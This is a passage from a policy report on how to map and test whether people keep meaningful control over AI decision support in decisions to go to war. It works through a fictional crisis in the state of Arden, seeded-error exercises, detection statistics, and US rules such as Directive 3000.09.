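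The method can also uncover decisions made long before the crisis. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a grid that sorts control measures by type (governance, people and organisation, or engineering) and by timing (before, during or after use). In Arden, somebody must have written the rule that lets a watch officer skip verification. That person probably had weeks to think about it, so the rule is also a critical decision point.

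With six dimensions at three levels each, testing a baseline and each single change from it takes only 13 versions. As with pairwise testing, an evaluator can miss problems that arise only from a combination of changes. For example, analysts might cope with half their usual staff or half their usual time, but not both.

The NATO dimensions also leave out willingness to judge, so an operator who approves everything by reflex could score well on all six.

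### Commands and feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding hazards in complex systems. It treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for causes in how the parts interact as well as in broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI because an AI system may work exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a disaster.

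An evaluator begins with the losses to prevent, such as an unnecessary war, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a leader who believes a false warning. The next step is to draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what controls whom, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. For each command, the evaluator then asks how it could cause harm. In Arden, one such command is the watch officer's instruction to send the assessment to the leader:

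- **Missing:** the officer holds back a true warning.
- **Wrong:** the officer sends a false one.
- **Badly timed:** the officer sends it before the analysts have checked it, or too late for anyone to act.
- **Wrong duration:** the alert stays in force after the launchers have gone back to their shelters.

Finally, the evaluator looks for causes. Barrett and colleagues examine the controller (which can be a person), its decision rules and picture of the situation, the process it controls, and the sensors, delays and equipment that link them. Arden's leader wrongly believes the check was done, because the procedure includes it and no message reports that the watch officer skipped it. STPA exposes this kind of gap well because a missing arrow is easy to see in a feedback diagram. The same diagram would show whether anyone can recall the order during its two-minute transmission.

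STPA does not estimate how likely each failure is. Six steps with three commands each, and four ways for each command to go wrong, produce 72 questions, and someone has to decide which matter most. Barrett and colleagues also cover only a simple control system. They leave out structures with several AI agents and structures in which a human and an AI control something jointly, much as they do in a government that uses decision support. Their worked example, an intelligence agency that monitors chats, does not include a decision to use force.

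### What each person can change

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort them by treating the whole system as a computation that sometimes consults a person. They count a consultation as a real query only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the process doesn't count. This gives three types of set-up:

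| Type | What the person can do | Example in Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the process continue or stop it | The leader can accept or reject a single strike plan |
| Endpoint action | Make one real choice, at the end | The leader picks from three plans |
| Involved interaction | Make several real choices along the way | Analysts correct the assessment, the software revises it, and planners then change the options |

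The classification helps an evaluator find roles that are only for show. A program could ask an official twenty questions and ignore every answer. To check, the evaluator can replay a case with different answers and see whether the result changes. If it does, that proves the answers can matter. If it doesn't, they might still matter in another case, and ruling that out requires a thorough analysis of the program. Chiodo and colleagues concede that real set-ups are difficult to classify.

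Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to have the greatest potential for safety, sensibly reasoning that each real query brings in human judgement and reveals something about what the machine is doing. But for decisions about war, their ranking undervalues the power to stop, though they themselves call stopping a crucial safety role. If the software's only output is a plan to attack, a leader who can only reject it can still prevent the war.

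They also do not distinguish a person whose approval the system needs from one who can only object. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls an approval requirement a gate and a veto window a switch. An evaluator can tell them apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Arden's leader is a gate, because no strike happens if the leader does nothing. The procedure may describe staff verification as a gate too, but the assessment reaches the leader even if staff have not verified it, so in practice verification is only a switch.

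Baum and Laux add that two people in the same position may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the machine or by relying on its output. Arden's lawyers know the law independently, but they know about the launchers only from the software, so they can catch a legal mistake but not a false warning.

None of this shows whether people use the choices they have.

### How much the person contributes

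Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human contribution with information theory:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

*Z* is the action taken, and *Y* is everything the automation did, including its recommendation. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain event. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows *Y*. The human share is zero if the software's recommendation is enough to predict the action every time, and 100% if it is no help at all.

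The worked example is an autonomous weapon used in fighting a war. The weapon and its operator each observe a different property of an object to judge whether it is a target or harmless. If the weapon is more than twice as good at this as the operator, measured by a standard index of discrimination, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, even though the operator can overrule the weapon at any time.

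A person who weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the machine's designers will rely less on the machine. When a weapon is three times as good as its operator, such a difference raises the operator's contribution to the decision from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%. Similarly, a leader who fears an unnecessary war much more than the software's designers did might contribute more to the decision.

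But a high share is not always good. Suppose that software labels half of all aircraft hostile and half friendly, and that its errors are evenly divided between the two labels. Four officers could then have these scores:

| What the officer does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0% |
| Corrects every error by software that is wrong 1% of the time | 8% |
| Reverses one label in ten at random | 47% |
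| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 100% |

The best officer in the table has the second-lowest score. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their example by assuming a perfectly rational operator, but evaluators can't assume that about real people. Evaluators should treat a low score as a reason to check whether the person catches errors.

The measure requires a record of many decisions under stable conditions, so it suits watch officers and analysts much better than a leader who decides once. It also does not account for time, and a gate and a switch get the same score if the person has the same information and makes the same choices. Evaluators should calculate it for each step. When Arden skips verification, the report to the leader only repeats the software's assessment, and the human share in that report is zero. The human share in the final order could still be high, because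 the leader may refuse for political reasons.

### From the map to a short list

The next table compares the shortened Arden procedure with five of the six conditions for meaningful human control. It omits willingness to judge because a diagram can't show it.

| People | Time | Information | Understanding of the software | Authority | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite operators | 1 minute | Raw images | Poor | Can flag a doubtful image | Only if the software uses the flag |
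| Watch officer | Almost none | The software's output | Partial | Can hold or send the assessment | Large |
| Verification analysts | None | Images and records of past exercises | Good | Can correct the assessment | None, because the officer skips them |
| Lawyers and political advisers | 4 minutes | The unchecked assessment | Poor | Can only advise | Depends on the leader |
| Leader | 4 minutes | The unchecked assessment and advice based on it | Poor | Full | Decisive |
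| Communications officers | 2 minutes | The order | Poor | Can check only that the order is genuine | None on the merits |

The analysts have the evidence and know where the software goes wrong, but they have no time. The leader has time and full authority but only the software's evidence, so another four minutes would help only if the leader used them to call an analyst.

To shorten the list, an evaluator can ask whether anyone later in the chain could still correct a mistake. If a satellite operator misses a blurred image, the analysts may catch it in the full procedure. If the watch officer sends a false assessment in the shortened one, nobody after that has the evidence to reject it. A reasonable short list for Arden would contain four places to test, each with its conditions:

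1. the release of the assessment, when less than 16 minutes are available
2. staff verification, when there is enough time but half the analysts are absent
3. the leader's deliberation, when the software offers only one plan
4. transmission, when new evidence arrives after the leader has given the order

These are only candidate weak points. The map shows that a false assessment could get through, but evaluators need experiments with people to find out how often it would and whether the leader would ask who had checked it.

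The result also depends on how Arden organises the work. If the analysts checked the assessment while the lawyers prepared their advice, all six steps would fit into 12 minutes, though still with no time to spare. The leader would then have a checked assessment without any change to the software.

### Failures that nobody imagined

One could object that people mapping a decision chain find only the failures they can imagine. Someone mapping the American officials' communications in advance would probably not have thought of an automatic contact suggestion.

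This is a serious limitation, but evaluators can often find a weak point without imagining the cause. The STPA question "what if the assessment goes out unchecked?" covers a rushed officer, a sick analyst, a broken telephone line and causes that nobody has thought of. Someone who asked "what if the wrong person receives the message?" would have found that nothing in the officials' set-up checked whether a number belonged to the person named.

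Evaluators can also draw on past incidents. The 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* fall into 12 kinds of failure, and some are cases that an approval checkpoint would have missed. A list of possible failures based on real events depends less on one team's imagination, but it includes only what somebody noticed and reported. There is no comparable record for decisions to go to war.

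Two teams that map the same chain separately can estimate how many weak points they have both missed. Suppose each team finds 20, and ten of them are the same. Each team has then found half of the other's list. If the teams worked independently and all weak points are equally easy to find, each has probably found about half of the total, which would be about 40. Together they have found 30, so about ten remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious weak points and miss the obscure ones.

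The objection is strongest when a whole step is missing from the map. If an aide privately asks a chatbot whether Boral is about to attack, asking about the official chain won't reveal it. An evaluator is more likely to discover this by watching people work through an unscripted exercise than by studying the map further.

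## How to test people at those points

In Erskine's 2025 report, Renic suggests using virtual reality to give people more or less time to decide about using force, and observing how this affects the quality of their decisions. He would also vary the screens and software in these simulations to find out which designs preserve people's agency. He doesn't say how to measure decision quality. Other researchers have tried several ways to measure human control in exercises, though most of those exercises were about something else.

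### Exercises so far

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend testing people and machines together in a laboratory before anyone relies on them, and propose three things to measure:

- **Experienced control:** whether people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews.
- **Moral ability:** whether they had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well.
- **Values:** whether they later consider the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

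Their own trial with eight soldiers and simulated robot dogs was meant to collect feedback on an early design and did not measure how many of the robots' mistakes the soldiers caught.

Some of the same researchers later measured control in an experiment. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had 21 people without medical training play a doctor in a pandemic. Each participant had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for each series of 16 patients. In one version the software advised them, in another they assigned some patients to it, and in a third it handled every patient by following instructions given beforehand. The researchers measured how much control people felt they had, how many decisions a medical expert judged to follow the ethical guidelines, and how well the decisions matched values each person had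 stated earlier. People felt more engaged and followed the guidelines more closely in the first two versions than in the third.

Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines a weak measure because a team can comply by coincidence. Someone who approved everything the software recommended would score perfectly if the recommendations were good. Their measure of values has a different weakness, because a person who changes their mind after reading about a particular patient would appear to have lost control, although they may have been thinking harder.

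Two studies have tested time pressure on military participants in wartime tasks. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers played drone operators with either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with four. These differences are small, and the researchers reported no effect of time or AI on how often people attacked. An attack rate cannot show whether people relied too much on the AI unless the researchers also know when its advice was wrong.

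*Split-Second Decisions*, a study with a very similar task, solved that problem by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but the effect was no larger under time pressure.

The Nuclear Biscuit, by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the peace researcher Moritz Kütt, is the exercise closest to a leader's decision. Participants put on a headset and play a US president who has 15 minutes to respond to warnings of a nuclear attack. According to Princeton University, students and Washington policy professionals took part in late 2021. Kütt said most people chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond, according to *15 minutes to save the world*, a news report reposted by ISPR, a society for research on virtual presence. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) provides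 transcripts of what participants did and of interviews afterwards.

In peacetime, a president's response to such a warning would be a resort-to-force decision. But the exercise tests the existing launch procedure, not AI advice. It also ends when an aide displays the launch codes, so it cannot show whether anyone would stop an order that had already been sent.

### A fuller exercise

Suppose Arden, the fictional state that detected missile launchers leaving their shelters, wants to know whether its analysts can catch a false warning. It recruits 52 of them, and each spends a day checking 60 of the software's assessments. They have ten minutes each for 20 of the assessments, five minutes each for another 20 and two minutes each for the rest, in random order. Six of the 60 are wrong, two at each time limit. Half the analysts use one screen design and half use another.

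**Scenarios.** Arden needs cases with a clear right answer to score people's responses. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* describes a sensible way to find them. Five officers rated 128 situations and identified 30 as morally clear, half calling for an attack and half for restraint. They rated another 55 as morally demanding. A second group of five officers judged those 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer in that group would have attacked. Arden could use clear cases to measure whether analysts catch errors, and hard ones to study how planners and leaders reason.

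The setting should also resemble the real job. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021), air force cadets and students operated a simulated drone and could sacrifice one person to save five. They were less willing to do so when the one person had a higher social value, especially in a military mission. An abstract dilemma could therefore misrepresent how someone would decide in a military crisis.

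**Time.** Arden tests three speeds because two would show that performance fell but not where. Studies disagree on whether having less time makes people rely more on the machine. Salatino and colleagues cite a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning drones to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25, but *Split-Second Decisions* found no such effect. These studies all set limits in seconds, so they don't show what happens when someone has two minutes instead of ten. The exercise should also record separately how long people take to notice, judge, communicate and stop, because an analyst who spots the error in one minute may spend four trying to reach the watch officer.

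Small differences in how a screen presents the options may greatly affect what people choose. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports on a survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch nuclear weapons when the list of options included not launching. Those who switched had mostly been choosing the option with the fewest deaths. In another study, Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found that more people chose a strike killing 100,000 civilians when the list also included one killing two million. Marketers call this the decoy effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the concern that biases familiar from supermarket shopping may influence leaders in a nuclear crisis.

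These studies did not involve AI, but software that drafts a list of options could create both effects. Arden's two screens should differ in only one way, such as whether "wait" appears on the list. Later exercises could test other features, including the on-screen reminders of a system's limits that Erskine recommends.

Participants need **a working way to stop** the simulated action, and it should be the one they would use on the job, whether that is a button or a telephone call to a busy officer. What happens if they do nothing should also match the real procedure. In the drone task by Salatino and colleagues, the next trial began when time ran out. If Arden's software sends its assessment onward unless somebody objects, the simulated version must do the same.

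Participants write a sentence or two explaining each decision before they learn whether it was right, because afterwards they might misremember their doubts or invent some.

### Planting the errors

Airports have tested people with seeded errors for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the machine reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result. Managers can measure what share of threats each screener catches without waiting for real ones. They also learn how often screeners flag harmless bags.

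Arden's version would seed wrong assessments among correct ones. A seeded error is useful if participants can discover it from the evidence they have, it doesn't give itself away by looking odd, and it comes from a weak point the evaluator has already mapped. For example, the software might report that Boral's launchers are heading for firing positions, using an image whose date shows it is from last year's exercise. The evaluator would give other analysts the same assessment with a current image. If people reject both versions equally often, they are not responding to the date.

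Some errors should be omissions. The software might report troop movements accurately but leave out Boral's announcement of an exercise, which is in another file. A test with only false statements would not identify analysts who check everything on the screen but don't look for what is missing.

The exercise needs enough errors to measure how often analysts catch them, but people are more likely to catch errors when they are common. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search for tools in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Arden's analysts will see one error in every ten assessments, perhaps a hundred times the normal rate, so they will probably catch a larger share than they would in their normal work. At a realistic rate of one in 1,000, however, the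 52 analysts would see only about three errors in their 3,120 assessments. Arden could reduce the problem by running a second exercise with one error in 60 assessments to see how far detection falls.

### Catching errors and being willing to object

Psychologists combine the share of errors that people reject with the share of correct recommendations that they reject, using a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

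d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of correct recommendations rejected)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. A d′ of 0 means people reject good and bad recommendations at the same rate, and a higher d′ means they tell the two apart better.

The underlying model assumes that every recommendation causes some amount of doubt, and that wrong ones cause more on average. People object when their doubt passes a certain bar. The measure d′ is the distance between the average doubt about wrong recommendations and the average doubt about correct ones. The height of the bar is −*z* of the share of correct recommendations rejected. Here are three invented results:

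| Group | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | d′ | Height of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten minutes | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| B: two minutes | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| C: ten minutes, under a chief who dislikes delay | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Groups B and C let the same share of errors through, so the detection rate alone can't distinguish them. But group B has mostly lost the ability to tell good assessments from bad. If its analysts do well again when they get more time, the loss is practical. Group C can still tell good assessments from bad nearly as well as group A, but rarely objects. More time would help its members little, but if they objected as readily as group A, they would reject about 70% of the wrong assessments.

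Group C's result may indicate ethical loss, but its members may instead have learned that the chief ignores objections, in which case the loss is practical. They may also be acting reasonably, since a high bar for objecting makes sense when errors are rare and a needless objection does serious harm. The evaluator can ask analysts to record privately how likely each assessment is to be wrong. If they privately doubt 70% of the wrong ones but object to only 30%, they noticed the problem and kept quiet. The evaluator can then tell some of them that every objection will trigger a review, and see whether they object more often. If analysts who have seen such objections work still stay silent about assessments they believe to be wrong, ethical loss is the most likely explanation. Only half of the analysts should give private ratings, because being asked may make people more careful.

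Group averages can hide large differences between people. A group that catches half the errors may consist of people who each catch about half, or of some who catch all of them and others who catch none. The remedy might be more time in the first case and different training or staffing in the second. But six errors are too few to judge an individual, because an analyst who catches 80% in the long run still has a one in ten chance of catching three or fewer.

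d′ is undefined in extreme cases, such as when someone approves everything and both shares are zero. The evaluator should therefore always report the raw percentages as well.

### Looking for moral reasoning

An analyst can score well on d′ without making a moral judgment. Petrov, who judged whether a computer was reliable, would have passed this test. The test may be enough for analysts and warning officers, because their job is to establish what is true. Planners and leaders also have to decide whether an attack would be right even if the assessment is correct.

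An evaluator can test this by keeping the facts about the threat the same and changing something that matters morally. In one version of Arden's crisis the launchers stand in open country, and in another they stand beside a refugee camp. The software recommends a strike in both. A third version changes only the name of the operation. If leaders refuse more often when there is a camp, but no more often when the name is different, they are responding to the morally relevant change. Evaluators need to agree that the camp is relevant, but they can disagree about whether the strike would be justified.

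Even this does not show why people responded to it. A leader might refuse out of concern for the refugees or about photographs in the press. Written reasons can help distinguish the two, and researchers can classify them fairly consistently. In *Robots in the moral loop*, two raters independently sorted 101 explanations by military cadets and reached an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters should not know which recommendations were wrong, or they may rate the reasoning more highly when the answer turned out well.

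The same study also shows that written reasons can be poor evidence of why people decide as they do. Its 62 cadets had worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command simulation. They then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 30 of them changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human advisers had about the same influence. At both stages, the cadets cited outcomes, the duty to protect, their own values and trust in their teammate as their reasons.

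Changing one's mind twice may be reasonable, since both pieces of advice raised real considerations. But participants' explanations alone cannot show how much the advice influenced their answers. To check, an evaluator could give some participants no advice and others the same two pieces in reverse order. If people's final answers depend on which advice came last, their stated reasons are probably not the whole cause. After the exercise, the evaluator can also ask each person what fact would have changed their mind, then add that fact to the next scenario and see whether it does.

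### Setting the pass mark

Boardman and McNeish reproduce draft requirements from NATO's research group that leave blanks for the numbers. For instance, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and act. Each project replaces the bracketed words with a number and tests the result with users in live or simulated conditions. Arden might require analysts to catch at least 80% of serious errors within five minutes and reject no more than 15% of correct assessments. Without the second limit, analysts could pass by rejecting every assessment.

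Arden should set the pass mark before the exercise, based on how much harm errors could do. Suppose Arden expects its software to issue two serious false warnings a year and will accept one reaching the leader every ten years. The analysts may then miss only one false warning in 20, so the pass mark is 95%. If they cannot reach that mark, Arden needs better software or another safeguard.

A result exactly at the pass mark is weak evidence that the true rate is that high. If 39 analysts each face one seeded error and 31 catch it, the rate in the exercise is 79%, but the true rate could easily be 70% or 85%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80% requires at least 36 of the 39 to catch the error. Analysts whose true rate is 95% would pass this test 87% of the time. Showing that the true rate is above 95% is much harder, because it takes 59 catches in a row.

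Evaluators also want to compare conditions, such as ten minutes and two. The number of people each condition needs depends on the two detection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average, *p̄*:

n = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk at 5% of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. Distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 50% takes 39 people per condition, but distinguishing 80% from 70% takes 294, so most exercises can detect only large losses of control.

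With three speeds and two screens, Arden has six conditions, which would require 234 analysts if each faced one error. It needs fewer because each analyst faces two errors at every speed. Two answers from one person give less information than two from different people, since a careful analyst is likely to catch both errors. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.3, they count as about 1.5 independent answers, so 26 analysts per screen are enough, or 52 in total.

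Arden should also name its main comparison in advance. If it makes six independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false result, the risk of at least one false result is 26%.

### Do the results carry over?

**There are too few real deciders to test.** Arden can solve this problem for its analysts and watch officers by testing them directly, but it cannot do the same for leaders. Other senior people are willing to take part. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that more than 30 senior congressional staff tried The Nuclear Biscuit, and Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes senior officials trying a similar simulation. But they are stand-ins for the leaders who would decide. A president who joined two exercises a year, with one seeded error in each, would provide only eight answers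 in a four-year term. Catching all eight errors would show only that this president's detection rate is above about 69%.

Evaluators can learn more about the leader's step by testing what information reaches the leader. They can plant a doubt with an analyst, follow it upwards, and check whether it is still in the leader's briefing. This test needs many analysts and advisers but only one person to play the leader.

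Simulations lack real stakes, and nothing fully remedies this, though realism helps somewhat. Van den Bosch and colleagues ran their experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds, and several participants described some of the decisions as oppressive. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, or make them panic or defer to the machine, so evaluators cannot just correct the results in one direction.

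Findings about practical loss carry over from exercises to real conflicts more reliably than findings about ethical loss. If analysts need four minutes to open and compare two files in an exercise, they are unlikely to do it in two when a war depends on it. People's willingness to object is much more likely to change when careers and lives are at risk.

People who know they are being tested look for tricks, so they probably seem better at catching errors than they are in normal work. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass. Evaluators can reduce suspicion by describing the exercise truthfully but broadly, as a trial of a new procedure. They can also check for its effect by comparing how often analysts catch the first planted error with how often they catch later ones. If analysts catch 40% of first errors and 80% of the rest, the 40% is closer to the rate in normal work.

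Airports test screeners during ordinary shifts. An intelligence agency could do the same by mixing false reports in with routine ones, provided that the software withdraws each false report before it leaves the analyst's desk. Doing this in a live missile-warning system would be reckless. The false alarm at NORAD in 1979 happened because exercise data got into a working computer.

Tests on real warning systems are usually secret, so outsiders will rarely see the scenarios or results. A government can let evaluators run the tests if they have security clearance and do not report to the unit they are testing. It can also publish the method, the pass marks and the number of participants without revealing what its satellites can see. Outsiders would still have to trust that it reported every test, including the failures. Registering each test with a parliamentary committee before it begins would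 make failures harder to hide, at least from the committee.

**Training to the test.** Once units know that an exercise contains old photographs, they will teach analysts to check dates. This is an improvement, but it may not help analysts catch other errors. Evaluators can keep some kinds of error in reserve and report the results on those separately. If analysts catch 90% of familiar errors and 50% of new ones, the 50% figure is a better guide to how they will do in a real crisis, which is likely to involve an error nobody has rehearsed. Analysts will tell one another about the reserved errors, so evaluators will need a continuing supply of new ones, preferably invented by people who had no part in training the analysts.

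## What should happen when a test finds that control is lost

Suppose Arden runs its exercise and the analysts catch only 60% of the false warnings, well short of the pass mark. Arden could give them more time, hire more of them, redesign their screens, restrict the software or stop using it. Because the exercise varied speed and screen design separately, the results should show which of these is likely to help.

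| What the exercise shows | Response that fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts catch errors in ten minutes but not in two | Add time or staff | The time may have to come from another step |
| Nobody could stop the action at any realistic speed | Move the human decision earlier | People decide with older information |
| Analysts catch errors with one screen but not the other | Change the interface | People may learn to ignore a new warning |
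| Analysts privately doubt the errors but don't object | Change what happens to objections | It depends on the superiors who caused the problem |
| Analysts pass in some conditions and fail in others | Limit the conditions of use | A crisis may not stay within the limits |
| Analysts fail in every condition | Remove the AI from that step | People may do worse without it |

Extra staff help most when the problem is volume. If 40 reports arrive each hour and each takes four minutes to check, checking takes 160 minutes of work an hour. Three analysts would be busy 89% of the time, which leaves little room for a burst of reports, while four would be busy 67%. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about five people, so Arden would need 20 analysts to fill four seats. A second analyst helps less with a single urgent warning, unless one can examine the image while the other looks through records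 of Boral's past exercises.

Moving the decision earlier suits actions too fast for anyone to stop, such as an automatic reply to a cyberattack. But as with any response authorised in advance, the facts may change before the software acts. If there is a 2% chance each day of a change that would have altered the leader's decision, the chance that at least one has occurred is 4% after two days and 97% after six months.

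Redesigning the display is often the cheapest remedy. It suits cases where people have the time and the evidence but overlook something, as the officer on the USS Vincennes overlooked the correct altitude on his console. Arden could show an image's date beside the assessment, or ask analysts for their own view before showing them the software's. After Minab, software that holds the assessment until an analyst has answered a specific question about it looks more promising than another warning light.

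None of this helps when analysts notice the error but keep quiet. Arden could let them send doubts directly to the leader's staff and tell them afterwards what happened to each one.

If Arden limits the conditions of use, it has to decide who enforces the limits. A watch officer with eight minutes left has a strong reason to ignore a rule that requires 12 minutes. The software could enforce the limits by automatically withholding its recommendation and showing only the images and sensor readings. Staff would then have to practise working without the recommendation so that their first time doing so isn't in a crisis.

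Before removing the AI, Arden should test how well people do the job without it. Its software issues two serious false warnings a year, so if analysts catch 60% of them, 0.8 a year reach the leader. Removing the AI would help if staff working alone would send the leader one false warning every two years, but it would make things slightly worse if they would send one a year. Arden should make the same comparison for real attacks that go unnoticed.

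After any change, Arden needs to repeat the exercise with new errors and check the whole chain, because giving the analysts four more minutes might leave the leader with no time.

### Slack and speed

Several of these remedies slow a government down. Renic thinks some slowness is worth having, because a process with every inefficiency removed breaks when conditions change. He compares such a process to the "just enough, just in time" supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Spare time lets people improvise when the software can't handle a new problem.

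He doesn't say how much spare time is enough, but the Arden crisis gives some idea of how much it helps. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of delay, Arden misses its deadline 41% of the time with no spare time, and 8% of the time with enough to absorb one late step.

The usual reply is that a slower state may lose to a faster one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and orders American agencies to adopt AI faster. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. Both statements are about military AI in general.

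The reply is most convincing in a war already under way, where forces exchange fire many times a day and small delays add up. When the decision is whether to start a war, the main question is how much harm a delay does. Suppose a four-minute check catches 80% of false warnings, and one warning in five is real. For every 100 warnings, the check prevents 64 needless attacks and delays 20 justified responses. It is worth doing unless a delay does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a needless attack. If nine warnings in ten are real, the check prevents eight needless attacks and delays 90 justified responses, so it is worth doing only if a needless attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a delay. These figures leave out real warnings that the check wrongly rejects.

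Governments can also make delay less harmful. Arden could build stronger shelters for its aircraft or spread them over more airfields, so that it would lose few of them by waiting four minutes. Either would be expensive, and Boral might mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack. But a state afraid of being slow has options other than making its leader decide faster. The case for speed is much stronger for collecting and sorting information than for authorising an attack, where a few more minutes can prevent a war.

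### Legal review of new weapons

A government is unlikely to pay for these tests and remedies unless required to. Some existing rules require only human presence, which a person at a screen satisfies, while others require effective control, meaning that the person can and will change the outcome when there is good reason to.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing in treaty law to a duty to test. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

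It is unsettled whether the article covers decision support. One can argue that targeting software is a means of warfare because it affects whom an army attacks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly proposes that US rules treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, systems like Lavender and Maven would need a review.

Legal reviews of weapons can easily cover automated self-defence systems, such as an armed underwater vehicle. They are much harder to apply to a program that advises a cabinet on whether to go to war, because nobody uses it to fight. Weapons reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, which arguably includes the UN Charter's limits on force. But they are deciding whether using the weapon would be lawful, so they need to know whether operators catch its mistakes only if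 that affects the answer.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires testing. A weapon must have performed reliably "under realistic conditions", according to a summary that the Department of Defense published with the 2023 version. Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review for "urgent military need". In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the Pentagon still said little about how it applies the directive.

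The exclusions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* matter more for decisions to go to war. The directive does not cover software that advises a president or autonomous cyber capabilities. It therefore excludes software that responds to a cyberattack automatically, even though such software could start a conflict without any further human decision.

The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and targeting recommendation systems. He also warned that adversaries could trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems to make the United States lose access to foreign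 bases. He told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war, but he offered no evidence for this prediction about leaders' behaviour.

In mid-2026 a House defence bill would have extended the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would have required "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the military planned attacks with AI. Because it did not describe what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS points out, an officer who approved an AI-written plan in 20 seconds could claim to have complied.

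The memorandum covers more than the directive, because it applies to intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and to all the AI they adopt. It requires systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to watch what a system does and what results, and to correct it when necessary. This comes close to effective control, although an operator who has the ability and never uses it would still meet the definition. Controllability is missing from the White House's list of qualities that testing and other measures must assure, which are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, which could fill this gap if they include the people who use the software.

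Suppliers could impose their own limits, but the Pentagon has resisted this. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It also describes coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contractual safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An elected government has a good argument for not letting a company decide how it defends the country, but it then has to set and test the limits itself.

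### Britain's rules

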